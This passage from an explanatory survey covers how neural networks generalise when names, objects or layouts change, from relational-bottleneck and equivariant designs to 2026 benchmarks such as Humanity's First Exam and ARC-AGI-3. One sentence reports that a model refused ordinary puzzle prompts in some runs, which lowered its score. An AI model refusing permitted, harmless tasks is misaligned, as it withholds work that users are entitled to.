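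Mondal and colleagues attached an Abstractor to slots of this kind. Each slot provides one vector for an object's appearance and another for its position. The comparisons use only the appearance vectors, and the position vectors serve as the symbols. The table shows accuracy when 95 of the 100 characters did not appear in training and each picture contained several characters, slightly displaced at random.

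| Design | Same or different (%) | Match-to-sample (%) | Distribution of three (%) | Identity rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN on slots | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.6 | 50.3 |
| CoRelNet on slots | 50.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| Transformer on slots | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

The two earlier designs fell to chance on three of the four tasks, although they had been nearly perfect with separate pictures. A bottleneck and slots are evidently not enough unless they are compatible. Mondal and colleagues' own network dropped to 50 percent on match-to-sample when they either stopped separating appearance from position or replaced the slots with a plain grid of 16 image regions.

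On puzzles with up to 144 objects and several rules at once, the Slot Abstractor solved 91.5 percent when the test puzzles were like those in training, but only 39.3 percent when they used values outside the training range, and 14.3 percent when training had never applied a rule to the colour of shapes. Guessing would solve 12.5 percent. Handling new objects in a familiar relation is therefore much easier than applying a familiar kind of relation to a new feature. The number of slots is also fixed, which is awkward for scenes with very different numbers of objects.

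### Comparing matching bits

Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci replaced the inner products with logic in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026). Their network, SLOT-DWN, turns each number in a slot vector into bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, the number 2.5 becomes (1, 1, 0). For each pair of objects, each small look-up table then reads one bit from the first object and the matching bit from the second. Tables that output 1 when the bits agree produce (1, 1, 1) for any two identical objects. According to Say Eren and colleagues, the network generalises because an unseen object's agreements with other objects are familiar, even though its bits are not.

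This wiring favours comparison but does not guarantee it. A table with two one-bit inputs can compute 16 functions, and only four of them give the same output when both bits flip: always 0, always 1, "equal" and "different". These correspond to the four relations that Tarski counted. Another of the 16 copies the first bit and so passes on information about the object. Accuracy on match-to-sample still depended heavily on the wiring, falling from 88.5 to 65.9 percent when training could choose freely which bits each table reads.

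With 95 unseen characters, SLOT-DWN scored 98.6 percent on same-different, better than the Slot Abstractor. On the other three tasks it scored 88.5, 84.4 and 91.5 percent, below the Slot Abstractor's published results. When trained on only two characters, it still scored 85.3 percent on same-different, against 66.5 percent for OCRA, an earlier slot-based design.

Its reasoning stage also needs far less computation than OCRA's: 0.2 million floating-point operations for a same-different problem, compared with 58 million. But the slot encoder that both networks share needs about 10,800 million, so the total falls by only around half a percent.

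The network did less well on grids of nine panels in which up to three rules govern shape, size, grey level and rotation. It was trained on simple geometric shapes and tested on new ones such as stars and card suits.

| Rules in the puzzle | SLOT-DWN, familiar shapes (%) | SLOT-DWN, unseen shapes (%) | Slot Abstractor, familiar shapes (%) | Slot Abstractor, unseen shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
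| One | 94.4 | 83.8 | 99.5 | 92.3 |
| Two | 84.7 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Three | 80.3 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 78.3 |

On unseen shapes with three rules, SLOT-DWN also scored below the 73.2 percent reached by DeepIQ, a 2019 system with a separate small network for each feature. Say Eren and colleagues suspect that comparing only matching bits makes it hard to combine rules about different features. Their network also depends on putting the objects into reading order, which suits grids but may not suit a cluttered photograph, and it can't handle a varying number of objects after training.

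### Words that can trade places

A network that is given symbols doesn't have to find the objects first. SCAN is an artificial language of commands, in which "jump twice" means the actions JUMP JUMP. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" also appear in longer commands. Ordinary recurrent networks got almost none of the longer "jump" commands right.

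Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, built in a group that permutes the four verbs and their actions together. Their network shares weights across the verbs, as a convolution shares them across positions. If π swaps "walk" with "jump" and WALK with JUMP, then

f(jump twice) = f(π(walk twice)) = π(f(walk twice)) = π(WALK WALK) = JUMP JUMP.

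If the network handles "walk twice" correctly, it must also handle "jump twice" correctly. It scored about 99 percent on the longer "jump" commands. With a group that swaps "left" and "right", it scored about 92 percent on commands containing "around right", a phrase missing from training.

The designers had to know which words are interchangeable. "Walk left" means turning left and then walking, but "turn left" means only turning left. If the group had also exchanged "turn" with "walk", the symmetry would have forced the network to make errors. The symmetry also doesn't help with changes outside the group. Exchanging words doesn't make a short action sequence longer, so accuracy was only about 16 percent when the test commands required longer sequences than any in training.

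### Statements that can trade places

Program code allows larger symmetry groups. Işık and Li's transformer, described earlier, respects every renaming of the symbols that its designer declares interchangeable. If the designer included the names of two built-in functions, such as "min" and "max", the network would have to treat them alike, although they do opposite things.

Pei and colleagues' transformer, which is invariant to reorderings of statements that don't change a program's result, outperformed existing code models on five program-analysis tasks without pretraining. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its dependence graph. If the graph is missing a dependence, the network could be forced to treat two programs with different results as equivalent.

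### Colours and directions in ARC puzzles

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a solver with about 76,000 weights that trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. CompressARC searches for a short description from which a small network can rebuild the puzzle, and it uses the network's output for the missing grid as its answer.

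The symmetry group includes swapping colours, rotating and reflecting the grids, and reordering the example pairs. Liao and Gu began with a network that treated all these changes as equivalent, again by sharing weights. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and about 35 percent in the training set. Large pretrained models had done far better by then, but had learned from vastly more data. The scores are for the whole method, so they do not measure how much the symmetries contributed.

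Many puzzles break these symmetries. If coloured blocks fall to the bottom of the grid, "down" differs from "up", and if only red blocks fall, red differs from blue. CompressARC can handle such cases because Liao and Gu added some layers that treat directions differently, and because the description that the network starts from can itself single out a colour or a direction. The solver's search for short descriptions discourages singling one out unless the puzzle requires it. This is more forgiving than the SCAN network, where choosing the wrong exchange of words would make some correct answers impossible.

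### What a person has to supply

In all these designs, a person decided what the network should ignore. Gordon and colleagues knew the grammar of SCAN, Pei and colleagues relied on the rules of programming languages, and Liao and Gu knew that colours in ARC puzzles are mostly interchangeable. The relational bottleneck requires less knowledge, because its designer does not have to list the objects or say which are interchangeable. But the designer still has to know that the answer depends only on comparisons between the objects, as it does for "Do they match?" but not for "Are they both cups?".

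The inputs also arrived in separate units: words, program statements, cells with numbered colours, or one character per picture. Slot attention is a partial exception because it learns to find the units, but its guarantee is the least secure, since a slot may cover half of one object and part of another. The successful tests with unseen objects used clean shapes on plain backgrounds. Mondal and colleagues also tried puzzles made from real photographs, using slots on top of a large pretrained image encoder. Their model solved 67.7 percent, compared with 51.2 percent for the best earlier network. The test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles, so this result does not show whether the model could apply the rules to unfamiliar objects in photographs.

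## Where do current models still fail when only the surface changes?

General-purpose models have no built-in invariance to changes in names, objects or layout, so they must learn from data which of these changes do not affect an answer. By late 2026, the best models had largely learned this for text. They still made mistakes on pictures that people find easy. A model could also get one version of a question right in every run and another version wrong in every run.

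### Four versions of each task

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that keep the logic and difficulty but change the names, the order of the clauses or the look of a picture. Pictures appear in 79 families, and the other 57 contain only text. In one family about coloured letters, the original prompt asks for the colour of the second letter in every word, one variant shows a neon sign and asks for the third letter, and another asks for the colours of the vowels.

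Four people tried each original prompt without a calculator or other tools. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four had succeeded. On the prompts they kept, people were right 91 percent of the time and usually needed about a minute.

Every model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is

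C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. This is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. With three or fewer correct answers it is 0. The main score multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 draws are correct.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but averaged only 85.8 percent when all 16 draws had to be right. Much of that drop comes from small error rates adding up. The scores would have been even lower if errors had been spread randomly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries, so random errors would have given it a score of about 70 percent (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It scored 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

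### Unreliable runs and difficult variants

A model can fail a family because its answers vary from run to run, or because it always gets one of the four variants wrong. Kelly and colleagues also define a single-draw family score, the chance that the model answers all four variant prompts correctly when it tries each once. The table compares the scores for three imaginary families.

| Correct answers out of six, for each prompt | Single tries (%) | All four prompts, one try each (%) | All four prompts, four tries each (%) |
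|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 96 | 83 | 33 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 83 | 48 | 1 |

The model in the top row is sensitive to the variant and gives the same result in every run. The model in the bottom row is equally accurate on all the variants but sometimes makes random errors. Its single-draw score is only 48 percent because each of the four tries is a chance to make an error. A low single-draw score therefore doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to the variant. Comparing one try at each of four prompts with four tries at the same prompt helps distinguish sensitivity from random error, because random errors would lower both scores equally.

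Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6 percent of single tries, and four tries at the same prompt were all correct 93.8 percent of the time, a drop of less than two points. If its failures on different prompts were independent, it would get four different prompts right about 0.956^4 = 84 percent of the time, a drop of roughly twelve points. Most of its errors therefore depended on the prompt rather than the run. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16 draws came from prompts that a model never solved in six runs, and half from prompts that it solved only sometimes.

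Kelly and colleagues then asked whether a model that fails one prompt tends to fail the others in its family. If the prompts failed independently, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families would be

0.938^4 = 0.774, or 77.4 percent.

If the model's failures always affected all four prompts together, the score would be 93.8 percent. The observed score was 80.5 percent, much closer to what independent failures would produce. The pattern is similar for the other models in the table.

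| Model | One try (%) | Same prompt four times (%) | Whole family, if prompts fail independently (%) | Whole family, observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 7.7 | 18.6 |

A model that could not do a task would fail all four versions of it, but this was unusual among the 12 best models. In 61 to 85 percent of the families where such a model made any error, it made errors on only one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. The model evidently can do the task, but some detail of that one prompt makes it fail.

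Different models often fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 runs, but failed only 11 times on the other three prompts combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand for ambiguity and consistent logic. But a picture can be harder to make out even when the logic of the question is the same, for instance because one object partly hides another. People tried only the original prompts, so some variants may be harder for people too.

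### Errors of perception

About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) or miscounting objects (23 percent). Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to sort the errors by cause. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting, it assigned the same cause in 84 percent of cases and classed almost the same share as perceptual.

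People had the opposite difficulties from the models. On the full set of original prompts, before those that people often failed were removed, people were most accurate on visual prompts (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76 percent). The models were most accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures.

Letting a model reason longer before answering helped far more with text than with pictures. The table shows Gemini 4 Carbon's score on all 16 draws.

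| Kind of task | Low reasoning effort (%) | High reasoning effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 55.1 | 97.5 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1 | 83.7 |
| Space and position | 67.9 | 73.1 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 |

Across all 18 models, extra reasoning raised object-counting scores by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 28.5 points for tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer. A likely reason is that a model can recheck a sentence word by word, but reasoning can't recover a detail missing from its representation of the picture.

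In another 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, or accepted a false premise. Suppose a river-crossing riddle normally has a boat for two, and someone rewrites it with a boat large enough for everybody. A model that still lists the original seven crossings makes the error Jacobsen and colleagues call excessive invariance, because its answer stays the same when the right answer changes.

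The benchmark is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five to seven earlier models had failed it. Most of the models in the final test came out after the prompts were complete, which reduces the bias against particular models but doesn't make the prompts typical. The right answer can also differ between variants, as with the coloured letters, so each family tests whether a model can apply the same skill four times, which is broader than invariance.

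Some failures were refusals rather than errors of perception or reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of runs, and counting these refusals as correct would raise its score on the 16 draws from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

### Misspelled words and hidden pandas

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a second test from the same month, gave much lower scores. It collects 2,876 questions about pictures, each with one short answer. A question entered the test only if three adults, each working alone, answered it correctly within one minute. Eight models had three tries at each question and received credit if any was right.

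Even with this lenient rule, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6 percent of the questions. Its results for particular abilities varied widely:

- recognising shapes, 89.9 percent
- tracing lines, 84.0 percent
- judging mirror images, 79.7 percent
- judging orientation from another point of view, 56.5 percent
- reading the content of a text, 45.3 percent
- counting, 27.5 percent

No other model did better at counting. GPT-6 Astra had answered correctly on 96.8 percent of single tries in Humanity's First Exam, so the choice of questions has a large effect on the score. Su and colleagues removed questions that were too easy for models, but did not say which models they used or how many questions they removed. Their results show that there are many questions models get wrong, but not how common such questions are in practice.

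Su and colleagues also examined individual errors by four of the models. In one picture, a speech bubble contained the made-up word "cirto", which all four models read as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. As with the altered riddles, the models gave the familiar version instead of the one shown. Another picture hid a panda in a pattern of zigzag stripes, and the models answered cat, tiger or fox. They apparently relied on local details such as the stripes and the shape of the ears, as the image classifiers often did in the experiments on texture and shuffled pictures.

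A third picture contained 106 rings of the same colour, and the models' counts ranged from 16 to 171. Counting 106 rings in a minute is not easy for a person either, although the question passed the human check.

Neither benchmark varied an object's position while keeping the rest of the picture the same, so their results do not show how many of these errors come from the uneven accuracy across positions described earlier.

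### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned grade-school word problems into templates so that a program could change the names or the numbers separately. Models that had solved the original problems were less accurate on the altered ones, which suggests that they had partly learned particular problems rather than the method.

Changing the names in a word problem tests a different property from changing the numbers. Suppose Anna has 3 bags of 4 apples. If Anna is renamed Tariq, the answer is still 12, so the model should be invariant. If the 3 becomes a 5, the answer should become 20. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) calls this second change numeric remapping, which keeps the steps of the calculation, replaces the quantities and works out the new answer. In the notation for equivariance,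 f(Tx) = T′f(x), T replaces the numbers in the problem and T′ corrects the answer to match. T′ is not a fixed rule on the old answer, though, because the new answer can't be worked out from the 12 alone, without the steps of the calculation.

Newer models lose much less accuracy on such problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic, each in its original and altered form. When the model reasoned step by step in words, its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and its answers to 1.8 percent of the problems went from right to wrong. Writing and running Python code did not make the model more robust. Code prevents arithmetic slips, but the model still has to translate the story into the right calculation.

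The result may not hold in other languages. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changed names and numbers in translated word problems. In Chinese, the median accuracy loss was 4.2 points for models with downloadable weights and 4.7 for closed ones. In Twi, a Ghanaian language with far less training text, the losses were 12.1 and 13.5 points. The calculation is the same in every language, so the models had not learned a method that works equally well in all of them. Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but model size had no clear effect.

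### Programs with renamed variables

Renaming a variable throughout a program gives a cleaner test than rewording a sentence. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) used CruxEval, a set of short programs whose behaviour the model has to work out. Renaming the variables had little effect on most models, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24 percent on the original programs to about 76.4 percent on the renamed ones. That is a loss of about 23 points, compared with an average loss of 4.3. The other leading model in the test held up better.

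GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76.4 percent when other edits changed the form of the programs but not what they do. Two quite different edits with the same effect suggest a common cause, so the names may not be the cause. Perhaps the model knew the original programs from its training data, and any edit made them unfamiliar.

Işık and Li cite a study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which edits of this kind, including renaming, reduced performance on coding tasks by up to 70 percent, though the average loss on CruxEval was far smaller. The result can also depend on the new names. If a test replaces "total_price" with a random string, the model may struggle only because the program no longer resembles anything a programmer would write. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of program repair, therefore uses a language model to choose natural new names that fit the context.

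Average accuracy can hide a lack of invariance. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and renaming the variables makes 10 of its correct answers wrong and 20 of its wrong answers correct. Its accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, although a fifth of its original correct answers depended on the old names.

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on code that describes computer chips and found a similar result.

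| Model | Change in accuracy after renaming (points) | Correct answers lost after renaming (%) | Correct answers lost after adding brackets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −1.0 | 10.2 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +9.8 | 19.5 | 27.0 |

New names may have removed misleading hints in some programs and useful ones in others. Adding brackets hurt performance more, although the brackets only made the existing grouping explicit, as in writing a + (b × c) for a + b × c. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because of how the models split code into pieces, the style of code they learned from, or something else. It also tested small, older models, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

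### Games with unstated rules

Models that depended entirely on familiar surfaces would fail at games they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of such games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and observing what changes. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100 percent means the model finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

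The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. By November, several models were close to 100 percent, but only in some test setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. In the other setup, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories.

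The table combines that report with ARC Prize's *Results* and with the standard scores in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup (%) | Best listed score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The models rank differently depending on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup but comes third in the other. The software around a model had already made a large difference in the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the weights,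 Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99 percent on the public games, although the system replayed low-scoring games and counted the better result.

A low score in the standard setup may therefore mean that a model worked out the rules and then lost track of them. ARC Prize still uses this setup to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and expects a future general intelligence to succeed in it.

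With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the human baseline, which is the median for members of the public who completed the level. In the standard setup, the model wrote notes on the games in its own shorthand, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the effect of each control. Such a description applies to any objects that behave the same way, whatever they look like.

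Smaller systems can also do well by keeping careful records. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card without internet access. The model tested guesses about the rules in short series of actions and saved both the confirmed and the rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

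A model can score highly on these games and still miscount mugs or misread neon signs. Each game is given as an exact grid of numbered colours, so the model has to group cells into objects but never has to separate a panda from its background. The model can also correct a wrong guess about the rules, because every action gives it new evidence, whereas Humanity's First Exam allows only one answer. ARC Prize also says that the games, unlike much of the real world, follow fixed rules with no element of chance. The benchmark is strong evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't present the same game twice with different colours or shapes, so it is only indirect evidence that they would play equally well if the surface changed.
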